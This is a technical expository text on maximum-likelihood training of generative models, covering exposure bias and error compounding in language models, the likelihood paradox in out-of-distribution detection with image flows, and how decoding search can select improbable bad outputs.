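Because the probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, log [p(x)/q(x)] is a sum over positions. Averaging it over the data gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(p||q) = Σ_t Σ_c p(c) KL( p(·|c) || q(·|c) )

The outer sum runs over positions t, and the inner sum runs over the prefixes c that can come before position t. The weight p(c) is the probability that a text from the data begins with c. A prefix that never occurs in the data has weight zero, even if the model often generates it.

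The reverse KL follows the same rule with weights q(c). *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this version for the reverse-KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

People misspell words and then carry on sensibly, so a corpus contains examples of recovery from human mistakes. But a model may make other kinds of mistakes, and maximum likelihood training gives very little weight to prefixes that are rare in the data.

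### Two models with the same loss

Suppose each text has 1,000 tokens. After any prefix that occurs in the data, the model puts probability 0.001 on tokens that never follow that prefix, and it is otherwise accurate. The probability that it generates a whole text without such a token is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.368, so about 63 per cent of its texts contain at least one. The forward KL is −1000 log 0.999, or 1.0 nat per text. The formula for off-support mass gives the same figure, since −log(1 − 0.632) is also 1.0.

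Suppose two models differ only in what they write after a slip. One returns to sensible text immediately, and the other writes noise until the end. About 0.1 per cent of the first model's tokens are bad, compared with 37 per cent of the second's. Their losses are equal on the training data and on held-out data, because neither dataset contains a prefix with a slip.

Between these extremes, a model might have a fixed chance of recovering at each token after a slip.

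| Chance of recovery at each token | Share of bad tokens | Forward KL per text, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 8.3% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 37% | 1.0 |

A developer can find out which row describes a model only by letting it write and judging the result by some outside standard.

### Exposure bias and imitation learning

Researchers call training on real prefixes teacher forcing. Exposure bias is the mismatch between those prefixes and the ones the model generates itself. Researchers worry that one error makes the prefix unlike those in the training data, which makes the next error more likely, and so on.

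An older version of the problem appears in robotics, in imitation learning, where a system learns to act from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. If the system steers slightly off course, it reaches situations the expert never encountered. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can compound. Their bound on how much worse the system performs than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

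The square comes from counting the steps that remain after the first mistake. If the model errs with probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers, a mistake at step t can spoil every step from t to T. Summing over t gives at most about εT²/2 spoiled steps, compared with εT if the model recovers at once. In the example above, the model that never recovers writes about 4.9 bad tokens in a text of 100 tokens and 368, or 75 times as many, in a text of 1,000.

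Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, point out that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with the log loss, where the prefix is the situation and the next token is the action. They apply the error range for behaviour cloning, from Tε to T²ε, to the total error of a text generator. A model's place in this range depends on how well it recovers from mistakes.

Exposure bias doesn't mean that maximum likelihood has the wrong target. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, note that teacher forcing fits the same distribution the model samples from. A model that matched the data distribution exactly would never generate an unfamiliar prefix.

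### Do errors compound exponentially?

The machine learning researcher Yann LeCun has argued that this problem dooms models that write one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At e = 0.001, this is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 per cent for 10,000. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula from LeCun's slides, including the condition "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model's training might pull its text back towards the truth.

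Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but separates its assumption that errors are independent from its assumption that a model can't recover from them.

Errors are not independent if they cluster in hard questions. Suppose a model never makes an error on half of its questions and makes one with probability 0.002 per token on the other half. The average rate is still 0.001 per token. The model answers 57 per cent of questions correctly at 1,000 tokens and 50 per cent at 10,000, where the formula gives only 0.005 per cent.

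But exponential decline doesn't require independence. The chance of an answer without a slip is always the product of (1 − e_t), where e_t is the chance of a slip at position t given none before it. If e_t stays above some fixed positive value, the product falls exponentially. It levels off only if e_t shrinks fast enough. This happens in the clustered example because the longer an answer goes without a slip, the more likely it is that the question was easy.

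The assumption that errors are irreversible matters more when only the final answer counts. If, at each token, a model makes an error with probability e and recovers from one with probability r, the chance that it is on track at the end of a long text approaches r/(e + r). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this is 99 per cent at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The chance of a text with no errors still falls exponentially with length, but many texts that contain errors will reach the right answer.

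Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often retract a step and try again, so a mistake isn't always final. These corrections don't show how many errors a model leaves uncorrected. Reinforcement learning can encourage recovery because it trains the model on prefixes the model wrote itself, including mistaken ones, and rewards it for reaching the right answer.

Accuracy at a single length isn't enough to choose between the two accounts. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly with 10,000 tokens of working. Under LeCun's formula, it can slip on only one token in 28,000. With r = 0.1, it could slip on one token in 23 and still end on track 70 per cent of the time. Miranda therefore proposes to compare how well the two accounts fit the behaviour of real systems that use a verifier, a program that checks their work. Longer working often goes with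 harder questions, so a fair comparison would have to hold difficulty constant.

In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant objects that text outside the training distribution can still be coherent and true. This is correct, since most valid long texts are missing from any corpus. The formula applies when e is the chance of a real error, which is smaller than the chance of writing something new.

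### Measurements of accumulation and recovery

Arora and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each passage up to a total of 512 tokens. Because p is unknown, they used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, as the standard. At each position they measured the forward KL from the standard's next-token prediction to the model's, once on real prefixes and once on prefixes the model had written. The excess is the percentage by which the total KL on model-written prefixes exceeds the total on real ones.

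| Method of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | | 0.03 |

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, which Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic growth in total error. Total error was still far below the worst case of T²ε, which at 512 tokens would make the excess about 51,000 per cent instead of 70 per cent.

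Ordinary loss did not reflect the difference because, by the chain rule, it is an average over real prefixes only. Across text lengths, its correlation was 0.9997 with the error on real prefixes but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes.

In the table, flattening the probabilities gave the smallest excess, even though it makes improbable tokens more common. The methods that avoid such tokens gave the worst results, and their texts repeated themselves endlessly. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness stops the model from drifting into repetitive contexts. Much of the accumulated error may therefore come from loops of probable text rather than from rare improbable tokens that set off a cascade.

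The standard is also imperfect. It is a fine-tuned version of the same kind of model, and nothing in its training guarantees good predictions after a strange prefix. The GPT-2 model being tested was also not fine-tuned on Wikipedia, so some of the excess could reflect a drift towards other styles of writing rather than mistakes.

Tianxing He and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing how a model continues real prefixes and prefixes it wrote itself. If exposure bias is serious, the model should do much better with real prefixes, and the advantage should grow with prefix length. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on half of a Wikipedia corpus, gave it 20 tokens of real text followed by 20 to 60 tokens that were either real or model-written, and had it write 20 more. On several automatic measures of quality and diversity, real prefixes improved the result by about 1 per cent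 or less, and the advantage showed no clear growth with prefix length. Prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results.

In a second experiment, they used a 16-layer model trained on the whole corpus as the data source, so that p was known, and trained a 4-layer model on its samples. The table shows how much further, in Jensen-Shannon divergence, the small model's next-token predictions were from p after other prefixes than after real ones.

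| Prefix | Increase in distance from p |
|---|---|
| Written by the small model | 1 to 3% |
| Real words in shuffled order | 87 to 89% |

The small model was a poor copy of its source, with a perplexity of 84 on real text compared with the source's 24, but prefixes it had generated itself hardly made it worse. Shuffled prefixes did make it worse, so the test can detect damage. When the model kept writing after a shuffled prefix, the damage shrank as the text grew longer, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery.

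Human judges broadly agreed. On a scale from 0 to 5, continuations of real prefixes scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 higher for consistency with the preceding text. Neither gap clearly grew with prefix length. The consistency gap probably overstates the effect, because a worse prefix is harder to continue consistently.

He and colleagues also argue that maximum likelihood protects against exposure bias. The effect would be large only if a model most often wrote the prefixes it predicts worst. But the prefixes that are common in the data are usually the ones it has learned best and writes most often. This argument is weaker when a method other than plain sampling chooses the tokens, as in the top two rows of Arora and colleagues' table.

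The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the 39 per cent excess under plain sampling built up in proportion to length over 512 tokens, it would be about 5 per cent at 60 tokens. The measures also differ, since the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.693, while a KL divergence can be very large at a few bad positions. Together, the experiments suggest that early models recovered from most of their mistakes but drifted slowly over hundreds of tokens, which short tests would miss. He and colleagues add that their test doesn't measure quality in general, since a model that ignores the prefix entirely would pass it.

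### When the model class contains the data distribution

Recovery matters less if slips are rare enough, and under some conditions the log loss makes them rare however long the texts are. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that the learner chooses from a finite class of models, that the class contains the expert's own behaviour, and that the n recorded sequences are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model with the lowest log loss then satisfies

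squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / n

where M is the number of models in the class and the distance is between whole sequences from the model and whole sequences from the expert. The length of the sequences does not appear. With a million models, 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0037. If a judge gives each text a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is then at most 0.061 below the expert's.

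The reason is easiest to see when the expert and all the models are deterministic. Suppose a model departs from the expert in a share s of sequences. It matches all n recorded sequences with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−sn). With the same numbers, the chance that any model with s above 0.0018 fits all the data is below 1 per cent. The model and the expert follow the same path until the first departure, so s is also the share of the model's own sequences that contain a departure. Even if everything after a departure is lost, this affects at most 0.18 per cent of sequences.

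This result is consistent with the earlier example, which fixed the slip rate at 0.001 per token, so longer texts contained more slips. With a fixed number of training texts, longer texts provide more predictions to learn from. If the same parameters make all those predictions, the slip rate per token can fall as the length grows.

If the model has separate parameters for each position, the logarithm of M and the bound both grow in proportion to length. Transformers instead share parameters across positions. When the expert's choices are random, as a writer's are, the bound on the shortfall in score shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

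Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture, so that the model class contained the expert. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. Relative performance did get worse with length on the task closest to language, in which a small GPT-2 had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's task becoming more complex, and they found that the expert's weights also grew in size. This evidence is indirect, so the bracket experiment neither confirms nor refutes the theory.

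### When no model in the class fits

Language models are probably misspecified, in which case the guarantee can fail. Suppose one text in 1,000 in the data is a corrupted file, and the class contains only two models. Model A predicts ordinary text perfectly but gives the corrupted files so little probability that its loss on them is 5 nats per token above the minimum. Model B predicts the corrupted files perfectly but makes a mistake with probability 0.004 per token in ordinary text.

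| Tokens per text | Forward KL of A, in nats | Forward KL of B, in nats | Faulty texts from A | Faulty texts from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 0.1% | 98% |

At every length, maximum likelihood selects B, although A is better for a person who wants usable text. A's advantage grows with length until nearly all of B's texts contain a slip.

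Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that this can happen in general. For texts of T tokens, minimizing the log loss can select a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the data distribution is of order ε²T, up to a constant limit, even if the class contains a model whose squared distance is at most ε². They also prove that if the true probability of a token is never more than W times a model's probability (log W is 5 in the example with two models), the selected model's squared distance is at most about T log W times the smallest achievable, apart from a factor for the permitted chance of failure and an error that shrinks with more data.

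Changing the per-token loss can't remove the error's dependence on length in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a class for which any method that fits one position at a time has an error at least proportional to T times the best possible error, where T is the text length. But the best possible error in their construction is only 2⁻ᵀ, so both errors are negligible for long texts. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee, but it doesn't show that every per-token loss does serious harm in practice.

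A different estimator avoids the problem. It compares models by the ratio of the probabilities they give to whole texts, and passes each ratio through a bounded function so that a few corrupted files can't dominate the choice. Its error is within a constant factor of the best possible at any length. But it has to find the model that does best in its worst comparison with another model, which is impractical for large networks. Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor even for a much simpler class of models, in which fixed features determine the logits.

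Access to an expert during training can also help by letting a learner practice recovering from mistakes, which can be easier to learn than perfect imitation. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that has only recordings of the expert must master the first step, and it needs more recordings the more complex that step is. A learner that can ask the expert what to do after its own mistakes needs only a few attempts. On-policy distillation gives a language model similar help by having a teacher score the text the model has written.

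## Does a low model density identify unfamiliar inputs?

Training does not determine how a model behaves far from its data, so a system would be safer if it could detect unfamiliar inputs and decline to act on them. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed training a second model on the inputs alone and distrusting predictions wherever that model's density is low. With images, however, unfamiliar inputs often get a higher density than familiar ones. This result, known as the likelihood paradox, is surprising because maximum likelihood raises the density at the training inputs and a density must integrate to 1, which would seem to leave little for unfamiliar inputs.

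### House numbers under a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles and measured its loss on SVHN's images of house numbers. They also trained it on Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits. A lower loss means that the model assigns the images a higher density.

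| Training set | Loss on its own test images, in bits per value | Loss on unfamiliar images, in bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The loss of the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs is 1.075 bits per colour value lower on house numbers (SVHN) than on photographs, or about 2,290 nats per image. The whole distribution of SVHN densities is shifted higher, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. A PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder gave the same result. However, Glow trained on SVHN assigned a lower density to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. Images of a single colour had the lowest loss under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per colour value. Yet the CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number.

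### High density with almost no mass

A model can assign a high density to an input that it never generates, because the probability of a region is its average density times its volume. In high dimensions, differences in volume can outweigh enormous differences in density.

The log density of a standard Gaussian at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, ‖x‖² for a random sample is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so it is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. The log density at the origin is therefore about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample.

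Samples almost never fall near the origin, though. They lie about 55.4 units away, and the probability that one falls within half that distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. The density in the ball of radius 27.7 is up to 10⁶⁶⁷ times that at a typical sample, but this ball has only 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the volume of the ball of radius 55.4.

The training loss penalises misplaced mass, whatever its density, and the SVHN results show that a model can give images a high density with very little mass. A second Glow, trained on SVHN itself, had a loss of 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. Suppose we mix this model into some model of photographs with weight ε. The mixture's loss on a house-number image is then at most the SVHN model's loss plus −log ε, as with the earlier mixture of good images and noise. A weight of about 10⁻³⁰⁷ is enough to match the CIFAR-10 model's loss of 2.389 bits per dimension, because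 the two models' losses differ by 707 nats per image.

So a model that generated a house number once in 10³⁰⁷ samples could still give house numbers the densities that Nalisnick and colleagues observed. By the formula for off-support mass, this would add at most about 10⁻³⁰⁷ nats to the model's loss on photographs, so the training objective would penalize it by practically nothing. This calculation shows that the paradox is compatible with a low training loss, but it does not explain why trained models exhibit it.

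### Why simple images do so well

One reason is that house numbers are easier to predict than photographs. Caterini (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, applies the split of cross-entropy into entropy and KL divergence to unfamiliar images. For images from a distribution r, the average loss under q is

H(r) + KL(r||q)

The SVHN model's loss of 2.057 bits per value is an upper limit on the entropy of SVHN, so KL(r||q) for the CIFAR-10 model is at least 0.332 bits per value, or 707 nats per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers badly, but it still gives them a higher average log-density than photographs because their entropy is low. If their entropy is close to the limit, the divergence would have to exceed about 3,000 nats per image before house numbers ranked below photographs. Expected loss equals entropy plus divergence for any q, regardless of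 how it was trained.

Unfamiliar data can also receive a higher density than the training data if they vary in fewer directions, a case considered in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the training data form a sheet in three-dimensional space, about 1 unit on each side and t thick, and the unfamiliar data lie along a line 1 unit long and t thick in both other directions. If the model gives the line a total probability of ε, the density there is about ε/t times the density on the sheet. With t = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻⁶, the density on the line is a thousand times that on the sheet, although only one in a million of the model's samples comes from the line. Giving the line this much probability raises the loss on the training data by at most about 0.000001 nats.

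This account explains why the paradox occurs only one way round. If the unfamiliar data varied in more directions than the training data, a high density over them would require a lot of mass. They would then appear among the model's samples, and the loss would rise noticeably. The account relies on small amounts of mass having little effect on the loss, but it does not explain why the density rises at house numbers in particular.

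Kamkari and colleagues turn to studies of network architecture for an explanation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general-purpose transformations that aren't specific to the training images. A flow trained on photographs therefore learns patterns that also help it predict images of house numbers. Detection improved when they changed the design of the coupling layers, which transform part of an image using the rest. Either result is compatible with the training loss, so which one occurs depends on the network's inductive bias.

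Nalisnick and colleagues offered a simpler statistical explanation. Colour values in SVHN have roughly the same means as in CIFAR-10 but smaller variances, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified Glow that stretches volume equally at every image, a rough approximation predicts a higher density for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, regardless of the model's weights. If the approximation holds, no training loss could have prevented this in that model. Moving the colour values of images towards grey raised their density, as the explanation predicts.

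Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that the claim that SVHN sits inside CIFAR-10 treats each colour value separately. A ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance, but the two do not overlap. They fitted a single Gaussian to CIFAR-10, including the covariances between all the colour values, and its density separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly. SVHN's house numbers must therefore differ from CIFAR-10's photographs along combinations of pixels that hardly vary in the photographs.

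The same study compared models of Fashion-MNIST. It measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a better score than a random unfamiliar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. MAF and BNAF are flows without convolutions.

| Model of Fashion-MNIST | Average log density on test images | AUC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 294 | 0.865 |
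| Small MAF | 613 | 0.918 |
| Large MAF | 1,749 | 0.735 |
| BNAF | 1,906 | 0.50 |

The two models that predicted clothing best were the worst at identifying digits as unfamiliar. Architecture matters, but removing the convolutions did not reliably fix the problem.

### Testing for typical inputs

If the model's own samples rarely have such high densities, one could flag inputs with unusually high densities as well as those with unusually low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built a test on this idea in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. A distribution's typical set contains the outcomes whose log loss is close to the distribution's entropy, and in high dimensions it holds nearly all the probability. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the typical set is a thin shell about 55.4 units from the origin.

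The test computes the average loss of a batch of inputs and flags the batch if this average is too far from the average training loss in either direction. The threshold comes from resampling held-out data. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test detected with Glow, at a false alarm rate of at most 2 per cent.

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
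|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Averaging over a large batch makes a small difference in mean loss easier to detect, but a system that must decide about one input at a time cannot average. Some datasets are hard to tell apart by density at any batch size. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of densities as the faces, so no threshold on density could separate them.

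*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the observation that the typical set and the region of highest density may not coincide. If so, the high density that the model assigns to house numbers may be correct. The true distribution of photographs may also have a high density there, in a region so small that nobody would ever draw a sample from it. The training loss would then not be the cause of the paradox, because a perfect model would show it too.

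### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the models estimate the density wrongly. The distribution behind CIFAR-10 would presumably never produce an image of a house number, even with unlimited samples. If its density is zero on such images, a perfect model would detect all of them, and the high densities that trained models assign to them are errors.

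They use a toy example to show how small such an error can be. The data are spread evenly over a million outcomes, and the model moves a hundredth of the probability to 10,000 impossible ones. Each impossible outcome then has probability 0.000001, slightly more than each real one, and the loss rises by only 0.01 nats. With 100 impossible outcomes, moving a ten-thousandth of the probability gives each the same 0.000001, and the loss rises by 0.0001 nats. This explanation depends more directly than the others on the fact that the loss is the same wherever the misplaced probability lies.

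The success of the typicality test is consistent with both views. An image whose density is mistakenly high also has a loss far from the training average, so the test flags it in either case. Zhang and colleagues also consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary. If 100 coins each land heads with probability 0.75, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, but the typical set excludes it because typical sequences have about 75 heads. Replacing any one typical sequence with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

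Their own view assumes that the true density at house numbers is zero, which they admit nobody can test. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere. This is true, but the density could still be negligible. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a house number typically differs from the nearest possible photograph by 0.05 per colour value. That distance lowers the house number's log density by about 38,000 nats, much more than the 2,290 nats in the Glow experiment. A perfect model of slightly noisy photographs could therefore still give house numbers a far lower density than the photographs.

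Zhang and colleagues blame architecture and maximum likelihood together for high densities on unfamiliar images. They report that a PixelCNN++ could keep a high likelihood on familiar images when it was also trained to lower the density of unfamiliar ones. So the architecture can represent a better solution than the one maximum likelihood training produced.

### Density depends on the coordinates

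Le Lan and Dinh's main argument is that even a perfect model's densities depend on how the inputs are described. Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose sides are uniformly distributed between 1 and 10 centimetres. Measured by side length, every size has the same density, 1/9 per centimetre. Measured by area, a tile with 1-centimetre sides has a density of 1/18 per square centimetre and one with 10-centimetre sides has 1/180, so the large tile looks ten times less probable than the small one.

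For almost any ranking of inputs, there is provably a reversible change of coordinates that produces densities in that order. A typicality test has the same weakness, because one can choose coordinates in which the density is uniform and every input is equally typical. A rule based on density therefore depends on the assumption that the chosen coordinates, such as pixel values, are the right ones for judging which inputs are unfamiliar.

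This argument doesn't depend on the loss. KL divergence is the same in any coordinates, so better training would not help. But the argument shows only that density gives no general guarantee, and does not explain why Glow fails in pixel coordinates. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also has an exception, because a true density of zero stays zero in all coordinates. The disagreement therefore depends on whether unfamiliar inputs are impossible under the data distribution or merely improbable.

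### Comparing two densities

The ratio of two densities at the same input stays the same when the coordinates change, so several detectors divide the model's density by that of a background model. Zhang and colleagues describe versions whose background is a model trained on perturbed images, a general image compressor, or a model trained on a broad collection of images. Both models give simple images a high density, so the division cancels much of the advantage those images have.

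For example, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers higher densities than photographs. If the Glow model trained on SVHN serves as the background, it gives the average house number a log density 707 nats higher than the CIFAR-10 model does, so the ratio correctly marks the image as unfamiliar. But this background model was trained on the kind of images the ratio is meant to detect. In practice, a developer has to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like, and the best ratio depends on that guess.

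Every test involves such a choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any non-degenerate score computed from an input, some other distribution produces the same distribution of scores as the data. For example, suppose we move each sample from an isotropic two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line through the centre, without changing its distance from the centre. The new distribution lies entirely on that line, but each sample keeps the same log density under the original Gaussian.

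Another common idea is to average several models. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many density models fit the same training data, and that a single maximum likelihood fit doesn't show where they disagree about unfamiliar inputs. But an ensemble can reveal this disagreement only if its own members disagree. When Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five independently trained Glow models, house numbers kept almost exactly the same density advantage, presumably because all five models had the same inductive bias.

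### Recent work

Researchers were still studying the paradox in 2025 and 2026, and several studies found that a better density model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) starts with a Gaussian model that fits the familiar data well and gradually replaces its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which worsens the fit but steadily improves detection. The paper also reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a more modern image model, can fail badly at detection. According to *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained flows detect unfamiliar inputs at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. Stopping training early does not always help, since Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model gave SVHN images a higher density than CIFAR-10 images throughout training.

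Changing the representation has given better results. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted a diffusion model to the features that a pre-trained encoder computes from images, and found that its likelihood performed as well as the best detectors. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that the coordinates matter, but it fits the explanation from low-level statistics equally well, because an encoder can discard much of the fine pixel detail.

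*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a flow to map each image back to the noise that would generate it, and tests whether that noise looks Gaussian. This test depends on the map the flow has learned, and Le Lan and Dinh prove that a different map can swap a familiar and an unfamiliar point without changing the overall distribution. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier methods for reducing a model to one or a few numbers derived from its likelihood, and instead keeps the likelihoods computed at every node of a network. Its method evaluates batches, so it does not address the harder problem of a single input.

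### Familiarity in language models

A developer might likewise use a language model's loss on a prompt to judge how familiar the prompt is. Texts have probabilities instead of densities, so changing units cannot alter their ranking. Le Lan and Dinh note that similar arbitrary choices remain, including how to divide text into tokens and which variants to count as the same outcome. If a common request has a thousand equally probable wordings, each has a thousandth of the request's probability, and a much rarer request with a single wording can be more probable than any of them.

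Language models can also assign higher likelihood to simple inputs than to ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary text has a loss of 3 nats per token, or 300 nats for 100 tokens. A prompt that repeats one word 100 times might have a total loss of 10 nats on the first few tokens and 0.1 on each of the rest, or about 20 nats overall. Measured by likelihood, the repeated word looks far more familiar than an ordinary prompt, even if almost nobody writes such prompts. Dividing by length does not change the ranking, since both prompts are the same length.

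A high loss can be equally misleading. A ten-digit telephone number adds about 23 nats if its digits are random, however many telephone numbers the model has seen. Jamba's start-of-text marker is a more extreme case because it is common as an input but almost never predicted. Comparing the loss with that of a second language model would partly cancel the effects of repetition and random digits, but the developer would again have to choose the second model to suit the kind of unfamiliar prompt they expect.

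## What happens when decoding or reinforcement learning searches this probability?

A small probability outside the data support does little harm when sampling from the model, because bad outputs appear only as often as their probability implies. But a search can return these bad outputs every time, because it ranks candidates by some property, such as their probability or a reward, and keeps the best one even if it is very improbable.

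Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.0001 to worthless answers that a flawed reward function scores above all others. By the formula for off-support mass, these answers add about 0.0001 nats to the training loss, and a user who samples one answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a worthless one. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With N = 10,000, the answer kept is worthless 63 per cent of the time.

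### Searching for the most probable text

Decoding turns a language model's probabilities into a text. A decoder can sample from these probabilities or look for the mode, the single most probable text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, and beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, but both can miss the mode.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search for the exact translation to which a model gives the highest probability. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the program can abandon a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the most probable complete translation found so far. They used a Transformer to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

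| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Mode missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was the empty string for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. In three other networks, one recurrent, one convolutional and one a larger Transformer, the empty string was the most probable translation for between 26 and 48 per cent of sentences. Beam search produced good translations partly because it failed to find the most probable output.

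Exact search can return the empty string even when the model gives it very little probability. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The model gave the empty translation a log probability of −7.91, or about one in 2,700. The best twelve-token translation, a complete and accurate sentence, had a log probability of −9.60, or about one in 15,000. Sampling would return the empty string about once in 2,700 attempts, but exact search returns it every time. If p never leaves this headline untranslated, the probability the model puts on the empty string adds only 0.0004 nats to the loss on the headline.

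Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the modes of language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. LLaMA's mode was empty for 70.7 per cent of them. Fine-tuning on complete responses reduced this to 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco. However, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. Empty modes were most common for open-ended requests. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that an instruction-tuned model's mode is usually good when it is not empty.

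### Why a good model can have a bad mode

Stahlberg and Byrne took the empty translations as evidence of a serious error in the model. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can have a bad mode, or most probable output, if a little of its training data is noise that takes only a few forms. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ abstracts would suit a scientific paper equally well, but a share ε of the training examples has one of ten equally common bad texts instead. Each bad text has probability ε/10 and each good one has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, so the mode is a bad text whenever ε is above about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If there were only 20 good texts, as there might be when translating a short sentence, ε would have to exceed one third.

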